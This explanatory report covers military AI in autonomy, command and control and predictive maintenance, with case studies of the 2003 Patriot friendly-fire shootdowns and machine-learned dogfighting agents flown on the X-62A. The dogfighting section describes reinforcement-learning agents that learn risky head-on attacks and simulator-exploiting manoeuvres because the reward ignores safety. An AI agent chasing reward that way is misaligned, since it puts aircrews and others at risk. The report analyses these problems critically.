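# Military AI for autonomy, command and control, and predictive maintenance: what defence programmes aim to build and how reliable it is

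## What the three kinds of system do and what reliability means

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a video or forecasting when an engine part will break. They use it mainly in three areas. The first is autonomy, in which platforms (aircraft, boats, ground vehicles, missiles) move and sometimes fight with little human direction. The second is command and control, in which commanders learn what is happening, make decisions and direct their forces. The third is predictive maintenance, which identifies equipment that needs attention before it fails. Most of the public evidence on how well these systems work is American, because the United States publishes the most audits and test reports. Much of the vocabulary therefore comes from the US Department of Defense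 (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

### One mission, three kinds of software

In an imagined mission, a brigade launches a surveillance drone to find out what is moving on a road forty kilometres away. The drone flies along the road without a pilot steering it. Recognition software on board picks a vehicle out of the video and labels it a missile launcher, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. That report goes to a command system, which already holds a radar report of something moving on the same road and a radio signal from the same area. The command system merges the three, a step called sensor fusion, into one track, which is a running estimate of an object's position, motion and identity. It then proposes, on an officer's screen, striking the launcher with one of the two aircraft on standby. Software that ranks, recommends or drafts options while a person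 formally decides is called a decision support system.

The choice between the two aircraft depends on the maintenance software. A model forecasts that a fuel pump on one will probably fail within the next twenty flying hours, so mechanics already have that aircraft open in the hangar and the other takes off. Under the joint targeting doctrine of the Department of Defense (2018), real planners also collect the maintenance status of aircraft when they match forces to targets, and they count maintenance failure among the things that lower a weapon's chance of reaching its target.

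Each piece of software can be wrong independently of the others. The autonomy software may have misidentified a fuel truck. The command and control software may have combined one vehicle's position with another's identity, because the radar picked up a different vehicle a few minutes behind the first. The maintenance software may have flagged a good pump in the hangar or missed a faulty one on an aircraft in flight.

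### Autonomy, and the human's place in the loop

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, distinguishes between autonomy and AI, terms people often use interchangeably. Autonomy means delegating a task to a machine, and AI is one way to get the task done. An old autopilot, for example, has some autonomy but no AI, while the command system in the mission uses a lot of AI but people still make the decision.

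A machine can also be autonomous in one function and not in another, so it helps to consider navigation, recognition and engagement separately. The drone navigates and recognises objects by itself. It carries no weapon, so other systems or people carry out any engagement (using force against a target). An engagement error may kill the wrong people, which is far worse than losing a drone to a navigation error.

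The Department of Defense distinguishes weapons mainly by how they engage targets. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot, and steer the weapon in its last seconds.

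A second set of terms describes where the person stands relative to a "loop" of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches the two sets roughly as follows.

| Phrase | What the operator does | DoD category |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Selects the individual target or specific group; the weapon may do the rest | Semi-autonomous |
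| Human on the loop | Monitors, and can halt an engagement that the weapon started by itself | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon and takes no further part | Autonomous |

These categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been able to find and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous by DoD's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A far more advanced missile is not autonomous if it homes in on a target the pilot chose. The same hardware can also change category depending on how it is used. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on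 each engagement, which puts the operator "in the loop".

The boundary is less clear in the field. An operator may select a "specific target group", which in DoD's examples can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a whole type of tank. Just Security describes a swarm of drones that sets out to strike such a formation twenty minutes after reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is hard to maintain that a person selected what they hit. The directive does not settle whether they may do so.

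The command system in the imagined mission falls outside these categories because it does not fire weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that recommends targets, even though such software also shapes lethal decisions.

### From detection to strike

US doctrine divides a strike on a target that appears during operations into six steps, often called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

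In the mission, "find" is when the drone detects a possible target. At "fix", operators point sensors at it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and they estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. "Track" means keeping it in view. If the sensors lose the vehicle behind a hill, the staff probably have to return to "fix", and perhaps to "find". At "target", the staff check the vehicle against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire), and lists of restricted and forbidden targets. They also choose a weapon, estimate the harm to bystanders, and get a decision from someone with the authority to make it. "Engage" covers the order and the attack, and checks on the target's identity continue until the weapon is fired. "Assess" is a first look at whether the weapon hit and what effect it had.

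Department of Defense doctrine places positive identification at the fix step and approval at the later target step. Recognition software works early in the chain, so the approving officer receives a target that has already been identified. If the software has mistaken a fuel truck for a missile launcher, the officer can carefully consider whether striking a launcher there is lawful and wise, and still approve an attack on the truck.

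When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, the doctrine also allows finding and fixing to happen almost at once, with much shorter coordination and approval afterwards. This saves time when a target is about to drive away, but it removes some of the chances for a second person, looking at different information, to spot an error.

### Four ways to look after a fuel pump

Maintenance has its own chain from sensor to decision, and mechanics can run it in four ways.

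- Repair after failure: they replace the pump when it breaks. This wastes no good pumps, but the aircraft may be in the air at the time.
- Scheduled maintenance: they replace it every 500 flying hours, say, whatever its state. Some pumps go into the bin with years left in them, and some fail at hour 300.
- Condition-based maintenance: they replace it when evidence of its condition calls for it, for instance when a sensor measures falling pressure.
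- Predictive maintenance: they replace it on a forecast. The pressure is still normal, but a model that has processed the records of many pumps puts the chance of failure in the next twenty hours at 70 per cent.

Usage varies, and many official documents use "predictive" for the last two together. *Military Readiness*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is one of them. It puts DoD's spending on weapon maintenance at nearly $90 billion a year, most of it for work done on fixed schedules or repairs after something breaks. DoD issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Some twenty years later, GAO found that the services had pilot projects on some weapons but that none regularly replaced parts because of a forecast. Officials had examples of success, including possible accidents averted on the Apache helicopter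 and the F/A-18 fighter, but generally lacked metrics to evaluate the results.

Forecasts are hard to check partly because mechanics act on them before the part fails. If they take the pump out at hour 280, nothing happens whether the forecast was right or wrong, so somebody has to open up the old pump to find out.

### Hand-written rules and learned models

An engineer can write a pump alarm as a rule that turns on a light if the pressure stays below a set limit for ten seconds. Anyone who reads the rule can work out when the light will come on. The Department of Defense test guidebook classes such programs, however sophisticated, as "just software" for testing purposes because standard software testing applies to them.

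In machine learning, developers give a model many examples with the right answers attached, such as 100,000 labelled pictures of vehicles, instead of writing the rule themselves. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels well. The model is a function f(x, θ) of an input x and parameters θ, and training searches for the θ that minimises the average error over the training pairs (x, y), where y is the label for x. An image model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and in general no single one has a meaning that a tester could check.

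That average covers only the training examples, so training doesn't directly constrain what the function does with an input unlike all of them. Engineers call the gap between the data in training and the data in use distribution shift. Suppose all the pictures of launchers came from summer deserts, and the drone now flies over snow. An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of labels and will pick one of them for any picture. Its score reflects how strongly the picture matches that label rather than the others, not whether it resembles anything in the training set. So a snow-covered fuel truck can be labelled a launcher with a score of 0.87, the same as a real launcher in the desert, and the system gives no warning. Hand-written rules also fail in situations nobody foresaw when writing them, but an engineer can at least read the rules and see which situations those are.

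Learned models can also fail in familiar conditions. The guidebook describes them as brittle, meaning that a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output. Physical machines can also change behaviour abruptly, but engineers mostly know where this happens. An aircraft's behaviour changes suddenly near the speed of sound, for example, and test pilots plan for it. For most learned models, no theory predicts where such changes occur, and they may be scattered through ordinary conditions. Good results at noon and at dusk therefore do not guarantee a good result at four in the afternoon. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, with testers deliberately searching for the worst cases.

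### Four questions about reliability

For a pump or a radio, reliability traditionally means the average time between failures. That measure suits software poorly because software does not wear out. For these systems, it is better to ask separately whether the component is accurate, whether its input data is right, whether the whole system works in use, and whether a person can notice an error and stop it. A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence of a good answer to the others.

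Measuring **the accuracy of the component** takes two numbers. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm. If the drone's software flags 50 vehicles as launchers in a week and 40 of them are launchers, its precision is 80 per cent. If 100 launchers drove past that week, its recall is 40 per cent. Operators can usually increase one and reduce the other by changing the score at which the software raises an alarm. If they raise it to 0.95, the software will flag fewer fuel trucks by mistake but miss more launchers. A single figure such as "90 per cent accurate" doesn't show this trade-off. Precision also depends on how rare the real targets are. In maintenance, low precision means mechanics throw away good pumps, and low recall means pumps fail in flight without an alarm.

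Even a perfect component gives wrong results if its input data is wrong. If the radar's clock runs one minute slow, a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour will be one kilometre from where the command system shows it. If a mechanic types the wrong serial number into the log, the forecast will be for a pump on a different aircraft. Testing the recognition software or the forecasting model on clean data will not reveal either mistake.

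Components that each pass their own test can still fail when used together in bad weather, over a poor radio link, or against an enemy who uses decoys. The Department of Defense directive defines failure broadly, to include jamming, cyber-attack, human error and faulty interaction between person and machine as well as ordinary malfunctions. Predictive maintenance also depends on the supply of parts, since a correct forecast can't keep an aircraft flying if the depot has no spare pump when the forecast arrives.

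**The person who could stop it.** Putting a person in the loop does not by itself ensure that they will stop an error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. It can lead to an error of omission, where the officer overlooks a launcher because the software raised no alarm, or an error of commission, where the officer approves the strike on the fuel truck although the video plainly shows a tanker. In the paper's starkest example, which does not involve AI, 736 people who ran British Post Office branches were wrongfully prosecuted because managers trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence that its figures were wrong.

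Better software may not fix this. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more such errors when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites that finding and also describes the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct output. Its example is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

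The same researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust than members of the public of similar age and education. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers do not claim to have proved that military training made the difference, and a twelve-minute survey for course credit is very different from working in a command post at night. An officer there also needs time to look, a source of information independent of the software, and a working stop control.

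Engineers use "assurance" to mean the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. For the drone, one claim might be that it will never leave its assigned area, and the evidence might include test flights, an analysis of the code that turns it back at the boundary, and records of what happens when it loses its satellite signal. If the developers later retrain the navigation model, much of that evidence will no longer apply to the drone in use.

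## Patriot missile batteries and the friendly aircraft they shot down in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground. A typical battery has a radar, a crewed control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Several boards investigated, and their published findings make these losses the best-documented early failure of an automated weapon. Patriot's software followed criteria that engineers had programmed by hand, so machine learning did not cause the errors.

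### How a battery told a missile from an aircraft

The radar measures an object's position and motion, and the computer turns those measurements into a track. The computer then compares the track's flight profile (speed, altitude and path) with programmed criteria for each class of object. A ballistic missile follows a high arc and comes down steeply and very fast. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own transmissions, heads straight for the radar.

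In 2003 the class the computer assigned to a target largely determined whether a Patriot battery could fire. Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. Batteries could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. A friendly jet was therefore in most danger when the computer misclassified it as a missile.

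Crews had a second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded signal and a device on the aircraft replies. Coalition aircraft in Iraq all used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, and there was also an encrypted version called Mode 4. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy missile, because a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed does not reply either. A missing reply was still one of Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as a hostile missile.

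The crew's next step depended on the operating mode. John Hawley, who worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, much of that time as an engineering psychologist, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with the engagement, but an operator must authorise the launch (the operator is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (the operator is "on the loop"). The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

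An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error was acceptable. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where tracks are easier to confuse. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use that mode.

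In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for the semi-automatic procedure. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriots shot none down, and the Army emerged from the war confident in the automatic mode.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, RAF Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, describes what happened next.

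A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They interrogated the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed the rules of engagement and fired. The track was a friendly aircraft, and its pilot and navigator died instantly.

The descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile because those criteria were very broad. Engineers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Crews drilled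 against generic threats and spent little time learning to spot false alarms.

Both forms of IFF failed, for different reasons. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit may not have displayed a warning. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The crew did not know their IFF had failed, so they had no reason to use the emergency procedure for aircraft without it. Mode 1 could not have helped because the battery had not loaded the codes.

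The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry judged that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the air traffic. The planners who drew the return routes had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

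By this account, the crew made the final decision to launch, but they had little information beyond the symbol and the missing IFF reply, both of which suggested that the target was hostile.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), a *Texas National Security Review* article on software and military accidents, reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

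After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still classify a track and select it for engagement, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to "ready".

A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 under this arrangement about a week after the F-16 incident. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* adds that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles.

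The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who controlled several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor hit the aircraft. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

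An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to do so after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. The director had either not known or forgotten, under pressure, that "ready" meant "fire". The design was poor in any case, because the commanders' new safeguard was a single switch and the same words were used for preparing it and removing it.

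### Nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by individual aircraft) during the thirty-day campaign. In that time, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, and the batteries engaged all nine. When there are so few missiles among so many friendly aircraft, a large share of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier are false.

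If each friendly sortie had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a false missile alarm, the software would classify about 99.99 per cent of friendly sorties correctly. Over 41,000 sorties, the expected number of false alarms would be about four. If the system also detected all nine real missiles, about 4 of its 13 alarms, nearly a third, would be false.

If there are F friendly sorties, each with a chance e of causing a false alarm, and M missiles, of which a share d is detected, then the share of alarms that are false is Fe ÷ (Fe + Md), which is one minus the precision. With F = 41,000, M = 9 and d = 1, this share varies with e as follows.

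| Assumed chance of a false alarm per sortie | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |

These error rates are assumptions. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and engaged nine missiles, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. That figure leaves out any false alarms that crews recognised and ignored. Hawley also counts two in 11. *Machine Failing* counts three in 12, but that includes the F-16, which fired at a battery and was not a Patriot target.

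Counting by sortie also understates how many chances the system had to raise a false alarm. There were about 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre, and several could detect the same aircraft, so the Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, and each carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, there would have been 200 false alarms, and 96 per cent of all alarms would have been wrong. The true rate must have been far lower than 1 in 10,000, but two aircraft were still lost.

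The arithmetic also wrongly treats all sorties as equally risky. The danger was greatest for an aircraft with failed IFF descending towards a radar, or one that two neighbouring radars were tracking. Aircraft use the same bases and routes day after day, so such a weakness is likely to produce several alarms in the same place.

The same error rate of 1 in 10,000 would matter much less in a war with many enemy missiles, where automatic operation makes most sense. If 500 missiles arrived while 500 friendly aircraft were flying, the expected number of false alarms would be 0.05, and trusting the screen would be sensible. It was not sensible in Iraq, where the Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one. The Board judged the largely automatic procedures a poor match for those conditions.

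### What a crew can do in a minute

After the losses, the Army general in charge of the air defence school asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the incidents, answered that people are very bad at this kind of supervision. They lose concentration when nothing happens for hours, and when something happens they first have to work out what is going on, which can use up the minute they have.

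The Army had made matters worse by cutting its crews' experience and training after 1991. It qualified operators largely through drills that tested whether they carried out the steps correctly, and gave them little practice with ambiguous tracks. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the official policy on human control. This is one experienced specialist's judgement, not the result of a controlled experiment. But Hawley had set out the main dangers in a 1992 working paper, and one of the Army's own investigators later said the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

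*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. They fixed the requirements early and left most testing by users until the end, when changing the design was slow and expensive. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in operator training. Many exercises had also revealed poor Mode 4 performance, and the Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix.

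The article argues that even experienced operators could have done little, because they had so little time and information. That seems right for most of what went wrong with the Tornado, because operators could not have made up for missing IFF codes or a missing data link through skill. In the F/A-18 case, a tactical director with more practice in that exact configuration might well have remembered what "ready" would do, though a clearer control would have been more dependable than relying on memory.

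### The case for automatic fire, and what changed

Hawley does not oppose automation in air defence. A ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to manage each step of an interception, and a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried. Crews can also trust the system too little and intervene when they should leave it alone. A missed interception can do far more harm than the 2003 shootdowns did. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Investigators traced that failure to a software timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart.

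Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 also supports the argument. The Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Board acknowledged that these missiles were relatively slow and stayed in one piece, unlike the Scuds of 1991.

However, lack of time justifies automating only the last minute before an interception. Days earlier, officers could have tightened the classification criteria, loaded the Mode 1 codes and routed aircraft away from the batteries without slowing any interceptions.

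After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, first took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each launch now needed the Air Force's specific approval, and ballistic missiles often leave no time to get it. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came. In 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

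In Britain, the commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, providing safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control through software and displays. It also found that the services' air defence systems could not reliably exchange and match their tracks. The Pentagon's later CJADC2 effort to connect sensors across the services addresses the same problem.

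The Army increased oversight of the decision to fire, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But the Army did not lengthen training substantially, and it still reassigned people before they became truly proficient. As of 2017, similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

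### From the Red Sea to the war with Iran

The closest recent parallel happened at sea, before the war with Iran. On the night of 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. As in 2003, operators had mistaken a friendly jet for an incoming missile. The data network linking ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and the strike group's IFF had been failing for weeks, but the watch team believed both were working.

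The mix of targets was much less lopsided than in Iraq. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes the Navy as saying the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the incident. The investigation describes a captain who had lost track of the situation and a team that could not help, rather than an automatic launch. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the responsible watch officer did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts most weight on too little joint training and on crew members not challenging the decision forcefully enough.

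The United States had lost at least four fighters to apparent friendly fire in the war with Iran by early December 2026 (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). Three were F-15Es that went down over Kuwait on 2 March. US Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, initially attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which could mean a ground battery, as in 2003 (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites sources with knowledge of the losses who thought that one or more Kuwaiti fighters had probably shot the jets down. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that a single jet may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Central Command declined to confirm the Kuwaiti aircraft's role while the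 investigation continued.

The fourth was an F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted it by mistake, following Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces. It was not clear whether anything had hit the jet before the pilot ejected. All seven airmen in the Kuwait and Hormuz incidents survived.

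In 2026, as in 2003, someone misidentified friendly aircraft while real attackers were also in the air, but the shooters were probably different. If the reports from Kuwait are right, both 2026 incidents involved fighter aircraft rather than a ground battery in automatic mode. Enemy aircraft also posed a real threat. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* notes that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian attack jets in the same week as the Kuwait losses. No public finding has yet blamed automated classification for any of the four losses.

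## Aircraft flown by machine learning: the X-62A and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Engineers wrote the criteria that Patriot's computer applied, but the software that flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in December 2022 had learned its manoeuvres by trial and error in a simulator. The X-62A is a research aircraft that flies with safety pilots aboard, and most of the public evidence on fighters under machine-learned control comes from its flights. The US Air Force is also buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. It ordered two designs into production in June 2026.

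### How software learns to dogfight

The training method is reinforcement learning. An agent, meaning a program that acts in some environment, controls a simulated aircraft. Many times a second it receives the state of the fight (its own speed, height and attitude, and the opponent's relative position) and returns stick and throttle commands. The simulator works out where both aircraft go next and issues a reward, which is simply a number. Training adjusts the agent's parameters θ to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

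J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and E the average over many simulated fights. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one. At γ = 0.95 it counts for less than 1 per cent, so a slow climb into a better position is worth almost nothing.

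The developers of the X-62A's agents trained them by running "billions" of simulations rather than feeding in reports of pilots' engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Unlike training a model to recognise vehicles, this method doesn't require people to supply the right answers.

The choice of rewards shapes the tactics an agent learns, and the agent gets no credit for caution unless the designers include it in the score. In an invented example, the designers give 100 points for a win and take away 100 for a loss. Head-on gun attacks that win 60 per cent of fights score +20 on average, while a more patient approach that wins 55 per cent scores +10. Training will therefore favour the head-on attack, even if half of those attacks end with the two aircraft passing a few metres apart. If the designers also take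 away 50 points for each such near miss, the head-on attack's average falls to −5, and training will favour the patient approach.

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested such agents in 2020 in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated one-on-one fights. The eight finalists' software ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one agent that had several policies (functions that map the current state to a command), each specialised for part of an engagement, and switched between them as the fight developed. Its developers trained it on progressively harder tasks, a method called curriculum learning.

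An agent beat a human pilot in all five of their simulated matches. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent had not yet trained on the rules that keep pilots safe. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and that the team added one before live flights. Some of the winning manoeuvres might therefore have damaged a real aircraft or brought it dangerously close to another.

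### Why behaviour changes in the air

A simulator only approximates an aircraft. It may get the airflow at steep angles slightly wrong, or leave out part of the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. If it omits 0.2 seconds of delay, a jet at 250 metres per second flies 50 metres further before turning than it did in simulation, and two such jets approaching head-on end up 100 metres closer together.

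Training can magnify these errors. Over billions of fights, the agent learns whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, which may include manoeuvres that work only because the simulator is wrong. Developers often vary the simulated weight, delays and wind between fights so that the agent can't depend on one exact value. This helps only with variations the developers anticipated, and a human opponent may still do something that no simulated one did.

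The flights did reveal such differences. Test pilots found that an agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, according to *Autonomy for the World* by Shield AI, one of the companies that developed the agents. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved in the next tests, but the account gives no figures. The fault was partly in the tactics the simulator had rewarded, and it took an experienced pilot in the cockpit to recognise it.

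### Twenty-one flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) moved the agents from the simulator to the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the aircraft made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022 with agents from ACE and from a parallel Air Force Research Laboratory programme. The agents fought only simulated opponents, ACE's at close range and the laboratory's from beyond visual range.

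In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is presumably their combined speed, since F-16s dogfight much more slowly. At that speed, they would close a 2,000-foot gap in just over a second.

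Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the official total as 21 X-62A test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, with more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights began. The test pilot school's commandant told Defense One that engineers could load a new version of the software while the aircraft waited at the runway, and that the crew could switch between versions in the air (*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024).

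The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either. This is encouraging but limited evidence. If the 21 flights had been independent trials of one unchanging system, the absence of interventions would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with pilots needing to intervene on about 13 per cent of flights. The system did change, often from one day to the next, so the evidence for any single version is weaker still.

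The team also trained and tested the agents on following rules. Some rules covered flight safety, such as staying within the aircraft's limits and avoiding the ground and other aircraft. Others covered combat training, weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that a video from DARPA, which runs the programme, claimed the aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight.

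Officials refused to say who won, citing national security. Hefron argued that a score would miss the point of the flights, which was to show that such agents could be tested safely. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, had been less guarded in December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying, "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test." The remark is heavily qualified by its reference to how the test was structured, and it does not make clear whether the wins came in flight or in simulation.

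Kendall attributed the advantage to reaction time. A very good pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and a computer about a microsecond, so in Kendall's view a person may supervise the AI but will lose by trying to intervene. The aircraft takes much longer than a microsecond to respond, so the useful gain is closer to the pilot's few tenths of a second. That can still decide a gunfight at close range, but it is a much weaker reason to rush the decision whether to attack, which officers can often make before the aircraft meet.

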